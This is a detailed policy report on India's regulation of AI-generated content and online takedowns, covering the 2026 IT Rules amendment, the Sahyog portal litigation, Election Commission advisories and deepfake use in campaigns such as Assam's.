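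The mission also sponsors national models. It chose 12 teams from more than 500 proposals, according to PIB, the government's press office. The teams include the start-up Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. By February 2026 the mission's data platform, AIKosh, offered 7,541 datasets and 273 models. *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs, Indigenous Models* (2026) describes the aim as sovereign capability.

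### An AI policy without an AI act

The Indian government has chosen not to write a general AI law for now. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 concluded that existing statutes on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover most of the risks, and that ministries could fill any gaps with targeted amendments. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint". Developers can release a model without a licence or a government test.

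The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had briefly tried a stricter approach. On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, it told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders and investors protested, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the requirement but kept an instruction that AI systems must not threaten the integrity of the electoral process. This is the clearest case of India's AI ambitions leading it to loosen a rule. The requirement was a check on developers, but it would also have given officials an awkward power to approve chatbots before a vote.

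### The summit and the investors

The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026. PIB contrasted India, where computing is publicly subsidised, with countries where a few corporations own the advanced infrastructure. But the largest pledges at the summit came from corporations. Reliance Industries pledged about $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035, mostly for data centres and the energy to run them. Each pledge is at least 80 times the mission's budget, though the companies can delay or shrink their spending.

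Foreign companies made their largest commitments shortly before the three-hour rule. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and in December Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four years. Meta has a joint venture with Reliance to sell AI services to businesses. Google and Meta matter most here because their platforms must follow the removal rules.

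### What the February 2026 rules cover

India regulates platforms through the Information Technology Act of 2000. Its safe harbour, Section 79, protects "intermediaries" (companies that store or transmit other people's content) as long as they exercise due diligence. The ministry defines due diligence in the IT Rules of 2021, which it can amend by publishing a notification in the official Gazette. Parliament may object afterwards but does not have to approve the change first.

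The amendment of 10 February introduced the term "synthetically generated information". It covers audio, images and video created or altered by computer so that the result seems real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take as genuine. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government portal, gives deepfakes and cloned voices as examples. The definition does not require AI, so a speech spliced in ordinary software to reverse its meaning could also qualify. An obvious cartoon of a politician falls outside the definition, as it does under the test that Brazil's electoral court adopted seven months later.

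The rules exclude three kinds of work, as SCC Online (2026), a legal publisher, sets out:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning;
- good-faith preparation of documents, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical examples, provided nobody ends up with a false record;
- use of software solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the content.

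The third exclusion probably covers subtitles on a Hindi speech, but not a clone of the candidate's voice giving the same speech in Tamil, because the software has generated the voice. The definition does not cover AI-written text, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, so the labelling duty does not apply to a chatbot that writes thousands of political messages.

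Companies whose tools can make synthetic content must use technical measures to block four categories: sexual and privacy-invading material, false documents, material on making or obtaining weapons and explosives, and depictions that misrepresent a real event or a person's identity, voice, conduct or words in a way likely to deceive. A fake confession by a candidate belongs in the last category. A visible label would make the clip lawful only if viewers would no longer believe it, and the rules leave platforms to judge that.

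Synthetic content outside those categories is legal if it carries a prominent label or, for audio, opens with a spoken notice. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata, including an identifier for the system that made the content, and must not let users remove it. The draft of October 2025 required labels to cover at least 10 percent of the image or, for audio, of the running time. Accounts of the rules differ on whether this requirement survived. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that the ministry replaced it with a general visibility standard.

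Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means before publication, and label uploads they confirm are synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows or promotes unlawful synthetic content, or fails to act on it, counts as having failed in due diligence and can lose its safe harbour. Companies had ten days to prepare, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The ministry's formal correction of 26 February, *Corrigenda* (2026), changed only references to the criminal codes.

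### Shorter deadlines

The amendment also shortened four existing deadlines, which apply to all kinds of unlawful content, synthetic or not. The legal news site Bar & Bench (2026) lists the old and new limits.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or an authorised official's removal notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A user's complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
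| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour limit may help candidates more than the three-hour one, because a candidate impersonated in a fake can complain directly to the platform without persuading an official to act. The rules contain no special procedure for campaigns, but they do require AI tools to warn users that misuse may be punished under the Representation of the People Act, India's main election statute. The Election Commission issues its own advisories to parties.

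As under other notice-based safe harbours, platforms take less legal risk by removing content than by leaving it up. According to Bar & Bench, a platform that takes content down in compliance with the rules keeps its safe-harbour protection.

### One notice from officer to platform

Suppose an Instagram video appears to show a state minister taking cash from a contractor, and the minister says it is fake. In late 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) tightened the procedure an official must follow to have the video removed.

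The three-hour period starts only with a court order or a written, reasoned notice from an authorised officer. A civil servant who issues a notice must hold at least the rank of joint secretary, or director where the government has not appointed a joint secretary. A police officer must be at least a deputy inspector general and have special authorisation. The earlier text set no minimum rank. The February amendment changed the wording on authorisation again, according to JSA. The notice must name the law the post breaks, describe the unlawful act and give the exact address of the post, so an officer cannot demand the removal of a whole category of videos.

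The grounds the officer can cite include public order, decency, contempt of court, defamation and anything that any law prohibits. An official who works for the minister in the video can therefore cite defamation, whereas in Brazil a politician who complains of slander generally needs a judge's order before a platform becomes liable.

The notice usually goes through Sahyog, an online portal that the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre set up to connect government agencies with platforms. If the officer sends it at 8 p.m., Instagram has until 11 p.m. In that time, its staff can check the officer's rank, the legal citation and the address of the post, but they are unlikely to establish whether the minister took the money. The officer does not have to show that the video is fake, and the rule does not provide a way for the platform to object or for the person who posted the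 video to reply.

Meta could still refuse. It would lose its safe harbour for that video but would not be fined automatically. Somebody would have to sue or prosecute and prove that the post was unlawful, which would be hard if the video was genuine. But large platforms must employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can be personally liable if the company fails in its due diligence, so a lawyer advising that officer at 10.30 p.m. would probably recommend removal.

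A secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, must review such notices once a month to check that they were necessary and proportionate. The reviewer works for the same central or state government that issued the notice. Polling day is often only two or three weeks after the final list of nominations, so the review could easily come after the vote. A user can go to a High Court sooner if they know who asked for the removal and why.

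### Sahyog in the courts

Since 2009, India has also been able to block content under section 69A of the IT Act. A newer practice relies on section 79(3)(b), which removes safe harbour from platforms that ignore a notice. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) covers both and appeared in October, amid protests over the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar.

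| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A power to order blocking | A condition for keeping safe harbour |
| Grounds | Sovereignty, defence, security, foreign relations, public order and incitement to related offences | Most of these, plus decency, defamation, contempt of court and anything any law prohibits |
| Who decides | The IT ministry's secretary, after a committee of officials examines the request | One authorised officer in the central government, a state or the police |
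| Time to reply | Normally at least 48 hours; none in an emergency | None in the rule |
| Review | A committee under the cabinet secretary, at least every two months | One secretary, monthly |
| Cost of refusing | Up to seven years in prison for those responsible | Loss of safe harbour for that content |

Neither route requires a judge, and section 69A orders are confidential. But the Supreme Court upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal* (2015) partly because of its procedural safeguards, and the newer route lacks most of them.

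X, Elon Musk's social network, challenged the practice in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. It argued that section 79(3)(b) only specifies when a platform loses protection and does not authorise any official to order a removal. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains X's view that section 69A and its 2009 procedural rules already provide that power. The government argues that section 79 lets it inform a platform of unlawful content, and that the platform then chooses whether to keep its protection.

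X's reading fits the statute's text better. Section 79 is an exemption from liability, and it would be odd for Parliament to write a detailed blocking power in one section and put a broader one, with fewer safeguards, in another. The government can reply that *Shreya Singhal* interpreted section 79(3)(b) as requiring a court order or a government notification, which presupposes that governments may send notifications. The dispute then depends largely on whether a notice that sets a three-hour limit and puts local staff at personal risk still only provides information.

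Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's case in September 2025. He also held that X could not rely on the constitution's guarantee of free speech, which protects only citizens. That makes the cases brought by Indians more important. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani each filed petitions in the Bombay High Court, and Digipub, an association of digital news publishers, is appealing in Karnataka along with X.

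On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed all four cases while it considered a government request to hear them itself, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government said it wanted one authoritative ruling because two High Courts had read *Shreya Singhal* differently. The Tech Trace's *Edition 34* points out that those courts were interpreting different clauses. The Bombay court had struck down a rule barring users from uploading posts that a government fact-checking unit had called false, while the Karnataka court had upheld a rule about how platforms remove unlawful posts.

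The stay stopped the challenges, but Sahyog kept operating. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). A single Supreme Court ruling would be useful to everyone, but the delay favours the government, which can use the three-hour rule until a court rejects it.

The Supreme Court has meanwhile considered the portal in an order on child sexual abuse material, a context in which few people object to it. The October order, *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), discusses Sahyog in connection with a national database for detecting such material, and also discusses exemplary fines for platforms and the need to move beyond section 79. A judge who values the portal for that purpose may hesitate to strike it down over its political uses.

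### The government's case for speed

False video spreads quickly and can hurt people before a court can act. ThePrint lists harms that preceded the rules, including nonconsensual deepfake pornography, impersonation scams and misleading clips during elections. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called deepfakes a serious threat to democracy when the removal limit was still 36 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*. In August 2026, his deputy, Jitin Prasada, presented the shorter deadlines to Parliament as part of the response to AI-made audio, video and text, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*.

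The argument for the three-hour deadline is strongest for intimate images. Most are recognisable without legal advice, the victim is identifiable, and each extra hour online does more damage. For fake political clips, the benefit depends on how fast officials notice them. If 10,000 people an hour watch a clip, 360,000 will see it during a 36-hour wait and 30,000 during a three-hour wait. But the deadline runs from when the platform receives the notice. If the police take two days to send one, another 480,000 people will already have watched the clip under either rule.

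### What critics can show

Critics object first that platforms will remove lawful posts. Newsreel Asia's *From the Editor's Desk* argues that judging legality in India often requires knowledge of satire, local politics and language, and that restoring a post takes much longer than removing one. Live Law's *Three Hours To Comply* makes the objection on constitutional grounds. A restriction on speech must be necessary, with no milder measure that would work as well, and must come with procedural safeguards. A court could ask why the ministry did not reserve the shortest limits for intimate images and fraud and give platforms a day to examine political speech.

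Their second objection is that officials use the power against opponents. Singh reports in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that posts by journalists, activists and political parties have been removed under section 79(3)(b). The Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC), an Indian digital rights group, found that most of the content removed after youth protests in May 2026 was political. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that the SFLC also counted 24 blocking orders linked to a bill on redrawing parliamentary constituencies.

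One interviewee, the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy, had a satirical post about that bill removed within hours at the IT ministry's request. The post targeted the DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, rather than the prime minister's Bharatiya Janata Party, so hostility to the ruling party cannot explain every removal. The ministry may have made the request under section 69A rather than the three-hour rule. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user, never learned who had asked for his video on seats reserved for women to be restricted.

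The largest figure in the debate comes from Meta, which restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025. That is about 30,000 a day, too many for lawyers to examine one by one, so software must have handled most of them. But Meta counts items, not orders, and one notice about a fraudulent advertisement could lead it to restrict thousands of matching copies. The new deadline was also in force for only part of the period, and a shorter deadline explains faster removals better than it explains a 194-fold increase in their number.

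The government says that most removals in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women. SFLC's finding could also be true, since the removed posts about a protest could be mostly political yet make up a tiny share of the national total. Outsiders cannot check either claim because the authorities do not publish the removal notices. Surya and Usmani received no answer to a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog, and only one police station in Delhi replied to their questions. A public register listing the date, legal ground, issuing office and web address of each removed post, excluding abuse material, would settle much of the dispute.

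### Light on developers, strict on platforms

India has declined to write an AI law for fear of slowing innovation, yet it gives platforms three hours to comply with an official's removal order. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because they affect companies differently. A licensing system would delay Sarvam's next model and might delay Google's. A removal deadline requires lawyers and moderators on call, a small expense for Google, which plans to spend $15 billion in one Indian city.

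The February rules also bind companies whose AI tools make images or voices, so some developers do bear costs. The government did listen to industry on those duties. Nasscom, the main trade association for Indian technology companies, warned during the consultation about overly broad definitions, technical feasibility and harm to innovation. The final text narrowed the definition, added the three exclusions and dropped the 10 percent label. The first two changes were probably improvements for everyone, since the draft could have forced a teacher to label a diagram. Allowing a smaller label is more of a concession, and it may harm voters who overlook the notice.

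The three-hour limit was not in the draft, according to JSA, so industry and civil society had no chance to comment on it. The ministry compromised on the duties it had consulted on, but added without consultation the one that most increased officials' control over what stays online. A government mainly trying to please investors would more likely have done the reverse. The government's guidelines favored existing law, which made it easier to add the limit this way. An AI act would have had to pass Parliament, where opposition members could have proposed a judge or an independent reviewer, but the ministry can change the IT Rules by itself.

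Government control over online speech had been growing before the IndiaAI Mission began in 2024. The blocking power dates from 2009 and the 36-hour deadline from 2021. In March 2026, a month after the summit, the ministry proposed a second set of amendments to the same rules, which it called "clarificatory and procedural". *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026*, from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, warned that the amendments risked expanding censorship and eroding due process. No reported ministerial statement links either set of amendments to investment talks, and investment announcements continued after the first set.

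The new deadline conflicts with India's AI ambitions in one respect, because it applies to intermediaries of every size. Google and Meta already have staff on duty around the clock who can read a legal notice in English or Hindi. A Bengaluru start-up with twenty employees and a voice-cloning app, the kind of company the IndiaAI Mission exists to support, would have to hire such staff.

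## India: AI in campaigns and the parties' online networks

India's three-hour removal rule applies to platforms, while the parties that make and post campaign material answer to the Election Commission, a permanent body of three commissioners that runs national and state elections. Most of the Commission's rules on AI are not based on a statute. They barely apply in the months before a campaign, or to accounts that no party admits to owning.

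### A code that Parliament never made law

The Commission's main tool is the Model Code of Conduct. It began as a list of dos and don'ts for Kerala's state election in 1960, and the parties have since accepted it. The Code applies from the day the Commission announces an election until the results. It bars parties from appealing to caste or communal feelings for votes and from attacking rivals with unverified allegations. The Commission enforces the Code under its general constitutional power to supervise elections. It can censure politicians, bar them from campaigning for a few days, or ask the police to act when the conduct is also a crime. It can also suspend a party's official recognition, and with it the party's reserved ballot symbol, but it has not done so over a campaign video.

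In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended writing the Code into law. The Commission objected that a court case takes longer than an election, which lasts about 45 days. The informal system can be faster, but only if the commissioners act quickly. In April 2019 the Commission's lawyer told the Supreme Court that it had little power to punish hate speech. The judges were sceptical, and the same day the Commission barred Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, from campaigning for 72 hours and his rival Mayawati for 48.

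The government has the larger say in choosing election commissioners. In March 2023 the Supreme Court set up an interim selection panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice. That December Parliament replaced the chief justice with a minister picked by the prime minister, which gives the government two of the three votes. Once in office, the chief election commissioner is as hard to remove as a Supreme Court judge.

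### The advisories on AI

The Commission regulates AI in campaigns through advisories, which are written instructions to the parties.

| Date | Timing | What the Commission told parties |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | Day before the third of seven phases of the general election | Do not publish deepfakes; remove them within three hours of notice; warn the person responsible |
| January 2025 | Before Delhi's state election | Label AI-made material prominently |
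| 24 October 2025 | 13 days before Bihar began voting | Cover at least 10 percent of the image with the label, or 10 percent of the running time for audio; name the maker; keep records |

The Commission issued its first advisory after the Delhi High Court directed it to deal with deepfakes, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign*. By the time the advisory came out, about 190 of the 543 constituencies had already voted. The advisory also told parties to report fake accounts to the platforms and listed the laws that already applied, including the penal code and the Information Technology Act (Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024)).

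The October 2025 advisory is the most detailed. Parties must put the label at the top of the screen in videos and name the responsible entity in the caption or metadata, according to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*. They must also keep internal records of who made each item and when, and show them to the Commission on request. These duties apply to every later election until the Commission says otherwise, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025). The IT ministry had proposed the same 10 percent label for platforms that week but later dropped it. In a press note issued during the 2026 state elections, the Commission asked for clear labels but did not specify a size.

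None of the advisories creates an offence. A party that posts an unlabelled clip has to take it down within three hours of someone reporting it. If a party posts a fake at six in the evening, a rival reports it at nine the next morning and the party deletes it by noon, the party has met the deadline, but voters have had 18 hours to watch and copy the clip. In Brazil, a candidate can lose their registration or office over a prohibited deepfake.

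Under the Representation of the People Act of 1951, appealing for votes on religious grounds and knowingly making false statements about a candidate's character are "corrupt practices". A High Court that finds one can void the election, and the person responsible can be barred from standing for up to six years. But a rival or voter has to file the case after the result, and it can take years. In one well-known case, a candidate won a by-election in Bombay in December 1987 after campaign speeches that appealed to Hindu voters. The High Court annulled his win in 1989, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in December 1995, eight years after the vote.

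The provision also covers only candidates, their agents and people who act with their consent. Since 1975 the Act has defined a candidate as someone who has been, or claims to have been, duly nominated. A party that posts a video before nominations open therefore commits no corrupt practice, whatever the video shows.

### What the Commission counts

Officials acted on more than 11,000 social media posts between 15 March 2026, when the Election Commission of India announced elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and West Bengal, and 19 April, according to the Commission's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026). These actions included removals, police cases, clarifications and rebuttals. The note does not include how many of the posts used AI or which parties they helped. One of the categories it lists is false narratives against the polling process or machinery, so the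 Commission was partly policing criticism of its own work.

Citizens also lodged 323,099 complaints through the Commission's cVIGIL app in those five weeks, and the Commission resolved 96 percent within 100 minutes. That rate is weak evidence of how well it handles AI content, because nearly three-quarters of complaints on the app in the first weeks of the 2024 campaign concerned illegal hoardings and banners, which an official can simply take down.

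At one point in the 2024 campaign, the Election Commission of India reported that it had received about 425 major complaints, roughly 170 from the opposition Congress party, 95 from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and 160 from others. It had acted on or "disposed" of 400. That total includes dismissals, so it does not show which party's complaints succeeded.

The Commission can act against the ruling party. On 4 May 2024 the BJP's Karnataka unit posted a cartoon in which two Congress leaders put eggs in a nest, to suggest that Congress favoured Muslims over disadvantaged Hindu castes. The post disappeared on 8 May, a day after Karnataka finished voting. The Commission had ordered its removal, as JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024) reports.

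### How parties have used AI

Most of the AI content in Indian campaigns has been authorised by the person shown or their party. In February 2020 the BJP's Delhi unit circulated a video of its leader, Manoj Tiwari, with his lips and voice altered so that he seemed to speak Haryanvi, a dialect many voters in the city use. By the 2024 general election such use was routine. The BJP used AI to dub Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches into several Indian languages. Candidates also hired firms to clone their voices and telephone voters, sometimes greeting each by name. Wired reported in May 2024 that companies had made more than 50 million such calls in the two months before voting began. One synthetic media firm, Polymath Solutions, was soon expanding to Canada and the United States, according to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology.

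Parties in Tamil Nadu have used AI to recreate dead leaders. In January 2024 an avatar of M. Karunanidhi, who led the DMK until his death in 2018, addressed party events and praised his son, the chief minister. A month later the rival AIADMK released a message in the cloned voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. The Election Commission's rules allow such messages if they are labelled, whereas Brazil bans deepfakes of both living and dead people in campaign advertising.

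*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study based on interviews with people who make and counter political content in India and Taiwan, helps explain why Indian campaigns used AI this way. Indian consultants and influencers mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the use of AI obvious because a clip that nobody mistakes for real carries less legal risk. They also valued the savings, and one consultant demonstrated how a few prompts turned a message that would once have been text or a still image into a video. AI also let small teams work in languages they did not speak, although the tools were still poor in many of India's smaller languages.

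More worryingly, the study also found that operators had AI reword material slightly for each account. They still paid people to post it, because labour is cheap in India. Platforms look for many accounts posting identical text, so the small differences hide the coordination from software and human moderators.

The attack video with the most serious consequences in 2024 was made with ordinary editing rather than AI. It made Amit Shah, the home minister, appear to promise an end to job and education quotas for disadvantaged castes, when he had been speaking about quotas for Muslims. The Delhi police, who answer to Shah's ministry, opened a case within days and arrested a Congress social media coordinator.

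On 10 September 2025, before the Bihar state election, the state's Congress unit posted an AI video in which Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream for using her name in politics. The BJP called it an insult to her, and Congress said that a mother correcting her son was not disrespectful. The Delhi police opened a case on 13 September, and on 17 September the Patna High Court ordered Congress to take the video down. The order protected dignity rather than preventing deception, since viewers could hardly have mistaken a dream for a recording.

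In the 2026 Assam election, both the BJP and Congress posted AI-assisted videos and graphics from official accounts, as The Assam Tribune reported.

### The Assam videos

On 15 September 2025, two days before the Patna ruling, the BJP's unit in Assam, a north-eastern state with a large Muslim minority, posted an AI-made video on X called "Assam without BJP". The video, about half a minute long, showed men in skullcaps and women in burqas taking over government land, tea estates and public places, and included the claim that the state would become 90 percent Muslim. It ended with a message telling viewers to choose their vote carefully, according to the fact-checking site Alt News.

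Congress complained to the police in Guwahati, the state's largest city, that Thursday. It asked them to seize devices from the BJP's social media department, have the post taken down and inform the state election commission, which was running a vote for a regional council a few days later (Deccan Herald). A senior officer confirmed that the police had received the complaint but had not yet registered a first information report, the document that formally opens an investigation (Madhyamam's *Cong files complaint against Assam BJP’s AI video; says ‘promotes fear, hatred’*). The Wire (2025) noted that the Election Commission of India had not responded and that appeals to religion are corrupt practices. The second point is correct in general, but nominations for the 2026 election were still six months away.

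In October two Supreme Court judges asked for responses to an application to have the video removed (Scroll's *SC issues notice on plea seeking removal of AI-generated video*). The journalist Qurban Ali and the senior lawyer Anjana Prakash had filed it within a hate speech petition they brought in 2022 (Supreme Today's *Hate Speech and Regulation of AI-Generated Content*). The video eventually disappeared from X. On 29 April 2026 the same judges closed a batch of hate speech cases, including one over the speeches at Hindu religious assemblies that had prompted Ali's original petition. They held that existing criminal law was sufficient and that complainants should go first to the police and then to a magistrate (Bar and Bench's *From 'goli maro' speeches to 'corona jihad'*). The judges are not known to have ruled on the video.

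The same account posted a second, more violent video on the evening of 7 February 2026, an 18-second clip captioned "Point blank shot". It mixed what looked like real footage of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, holding an air rifle with AI images of two men in skullcaps coming under fire. One of them was Gaurav Gogoi, the state's Congress leader, according to ThePrint's *BJP leadership told Assam unit to kill Himanta shooting video* (2026). Eleven days earlier, Sarma had publicly urged people to make life difficult for "Miya", a pejorative term for Muslims of Bengali origin. He later said he meant illegal immigrants from Bangladesh.

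The clip drew more than a million views before it disappeared the next day. Alt News could not establish whether X or the party had removed it, but noted that it broke several of X's rules on violent and hateful content. BJP sources told ThePrint that the national leadership had ordered the deletion. The video appeared while Modi was visiting Malaysia, a Muslim-majority country, and an opposition MP had already drawn the Malaysian prime minister's attention to it.

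The state party blamed Ron Bikash Gaurav, a co-convenor of its social media team, and removed him from the role. A senior leader told the news agency PTI that Gaurav had uploaded the clip without authorisation or proper vetting (DT Next's *Assam BJP social media co-convenor removed for uploading controversial video*). The state party president, who had appointed Gaurav in August 2025, said the party did not support the idea of targeting Muslims with bullets (Scroll). Sarma said he had not seen the video. An unauthorised upload is a plausible explanation for this video, but it does not account for the September video, which came from the same account and which the party did not disown in this way.

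Two communist parties and other petitioners went to the Supreme Court, which sent them to the Gauhati High Court, which covers Assam, on 16 February and called their direct approach a calculated effort to demoralise the high courts (The Wire). The High Court asked Sarma, the state, the central government and the police chief to respond on 26 February, and remarked on a "fissiparous tendency" in the statements attributed to Sarma (Rediff's *HC notice to Assam CM Himanta over hate speech PILs* (2026)). It decided it did not yet need to hear from the BJP and issued no restraining order. The judges expected the pending case to act as a "normal restraint" (SabrangIndia).

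Assam voted on 9 April, before the next hearing on 21 April. By that hearing, the petitioners said, Sarma had made further remarks of the same kind. The court gave him another four weeks to reply and again declined to restrain him, and the chief justice observed that the "vulnerable days are over" (Upadhyay (2026), in *Assam CM Continued Provocative Remarks After Court Issued Notice To Him*). On 28 May, Sarma told the court that the petitions relied on photocopied press clippings, and that isolated lines from them could distort his meaning (Upadhyay (2026), in *Selective Parts From Interviews Can Distort True Meaning*). He had remained chief minister after the election.

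| Posted | Video and account | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2024 | Egg cartoon, Karnataka BJP | Election Commission | Deleted after four days |
| 10 September 2025 | Modi's late mother, Bihar Congress | Delhi police, Patna High Court | Police case in three days; removal order in seven |
| 15 September 2025 | "Assam without BJP", Assam BJP | Supreme Court | Request for responses in October; no known ruling on the video |
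| 7 February 2026 | "Point blank shot", Assam BJP | BJP national leadership | Deleted by the next day |

Four cases are too few to prove bias. Different police forces and courts handled them, and a judge may find it easier to rule on one dead woman's dignity than on hostility towards a whole community. The Commission also had a formal reason not to act in Assam, since the Model Code for the state election began only on 15 March 2026. But the criminal law on promoting enmity between communities applies all year, and the officials who could have enforced it in Assam worked for a government led by Sarma, who appears in the second video. They and their counterparts in Delhi could also have sent X a removal notice, but nobody has reported that they did. In July 2026, when a fake AI image of Sarma circulated, his office announced that a police case had been filed (The Sentinel's *CMO says FIR filed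 over fake, morphed AI image* (2026)).

### How much of the content is AI

The best baseline for India predates the 2024 election. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* uses over a million items from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups, shared by about 400 people in villages in northern and central India. Researchers checked by hand roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or about 0.6 percent at most, showed signs of AI. They included fake pictures of a new railway station in Ayodhya, a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims, and some soft pornography.

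*How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) reported on a larger sample of roughly two million messages. During the election, Garimella estimated that AI content made up "maybe 1%" of what his team saw, and fact-checkers said that most fakes used simple editing or false captions (BusinessWorld, *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*). The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which examines suspect clips for Indian fact-checkers, saw few deepfakes and more synthetic audio (World Economic Forum, 2024).

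The WhatsApp study relied on volunteer donors rather than a random sample, AI-written Hindi text is hard to recognise, and the method did not capture voice-cloned phone calls. The study also dates from 2023, when convincing video was much harder to make. Garimella's explanation for the low figure may have held up better than the figure itself. The explanation is that the BJP already had a large network for distributing content on WhatsApp, so cheaper production added little.

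AI-made items can be a small share of viral content even when surveys report wide exposure to them. An October 2026 press report said that 75 percent of voters encountered synthetic media during the 2024 campaign, though it named no source. If one viral item in 200 is AI-made, someone who sees 300 viral items has a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one that is (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰).

The main count from 2026 comes from Assam. The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a Dutch advocacy group, examined more than 2,400 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X from November 2025 to early April 2026. It judged that at least 432 of them, about 18 percent, were likely made with AI. Those posts had 45 million views in total. They included 31 deepfakes of Gogoi, some of which showed him singing Pakistan's national anthem or meeting its army chief. Others were "talking head" videos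 in which invented young Assamese women spoke about threats to their culture (BOOM (2026)).

This 18 percent does not mean that AI's share had grown thirtyfold since 2023, because DAHRD was looking for anti-Muslim and pro-BJP campaigning, whereas Garimella took whatever had gone viral in the donors' groups. Some of DAHRD's figures are also doubtful. It gives the 273 accounts it studied a combined reach of over 400 million, more than ten times the population of Assam, so the total must count many people repeatedly or include followers elsewhere. BOOM reports that most of the AI posts had no label, but the unlabelled posts it lists, 64 on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, make up only 40 percent of the 432. Another DAHRD analysis, of 8,635 posts, found that AI posts had only about 1.4 million views (The Quint).

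Much of that gap probably comes from one Instagram account, Politooons. It posted 102 AI reels that supported BJP themes and drew 40.2 million views, 88 percent of DAHRD's total. The other 330 or so posts together drew about 5.5 million. DAHRD calls Politooons a coordinated operation, but no one has shown who runs it or whether any party pays for it.

DAHRD also listed 119 breaches of the Model Code, 15 of them on Sarma's personal account, and found that none had led to a public removal or penalty. Scroll reported the findings two days before the vote. The findings do not directly contradict the Commission's figure of 11,000 actions, because DAHRD classified the breaches itself and the Commission may have acted on other posts. Anyone could compare the two lists if the Commission published the addresses of the posts it acted on.

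### Party cells and proxy pages

Indian parties run large social media departments, known as IT cells. The BJP's is the biggest, with staff and volunteers from the national level down to districts. An IT cell's campaigning becomes a domestic influence operation when the cell hides who is posting or how many people are behind a message.

Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021) joined hundreds of WhatsApp groups that supported the BJP and tracked 75 campaigns to get hashtags trending on Twitter around the 2019 election. Organisers sent volunteers a set time and a document of ready-made tweets, and the volunteers posted them together so that the topic looked spontaneous. Because the volunteers were real people using their own accounts, the practice was hard to stop under rules against fake accounts.

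In 2018 Amit Shah, then president of the BJP, told volunteers in Rajasthan that the party could get any message to the public, true or fake. He mentioned WhatsApp groups with 3.2 million members in Uttar Pradesh, but also told the volunteers not to spread falsehoods. In the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, the political scientist Gilles Verniers says disinformation has long been a key part of political strategy in India.

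Opposition parties have also been linked to deceptive online networks. In April 2019 Facebook removed 687 pages and accounts, with about 206,000 followers, that it said had hidden their links to people in a Congress IT cell. Congress said that none of its official pages were affected. On the same day Facebook removed 15 pages, groups and accounts linked to Silver Touch, an Indian IT firm. Their main page supported the BJP and had 2.6 million followers. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, later described fake-account networks that had boosted politicians from the BJP, Congress and the Aam Aadmi Party. She said Facebook took down the others but stalled on one after finding a link to a BJP member of parliament. Facebook disputed her account of its priorities.

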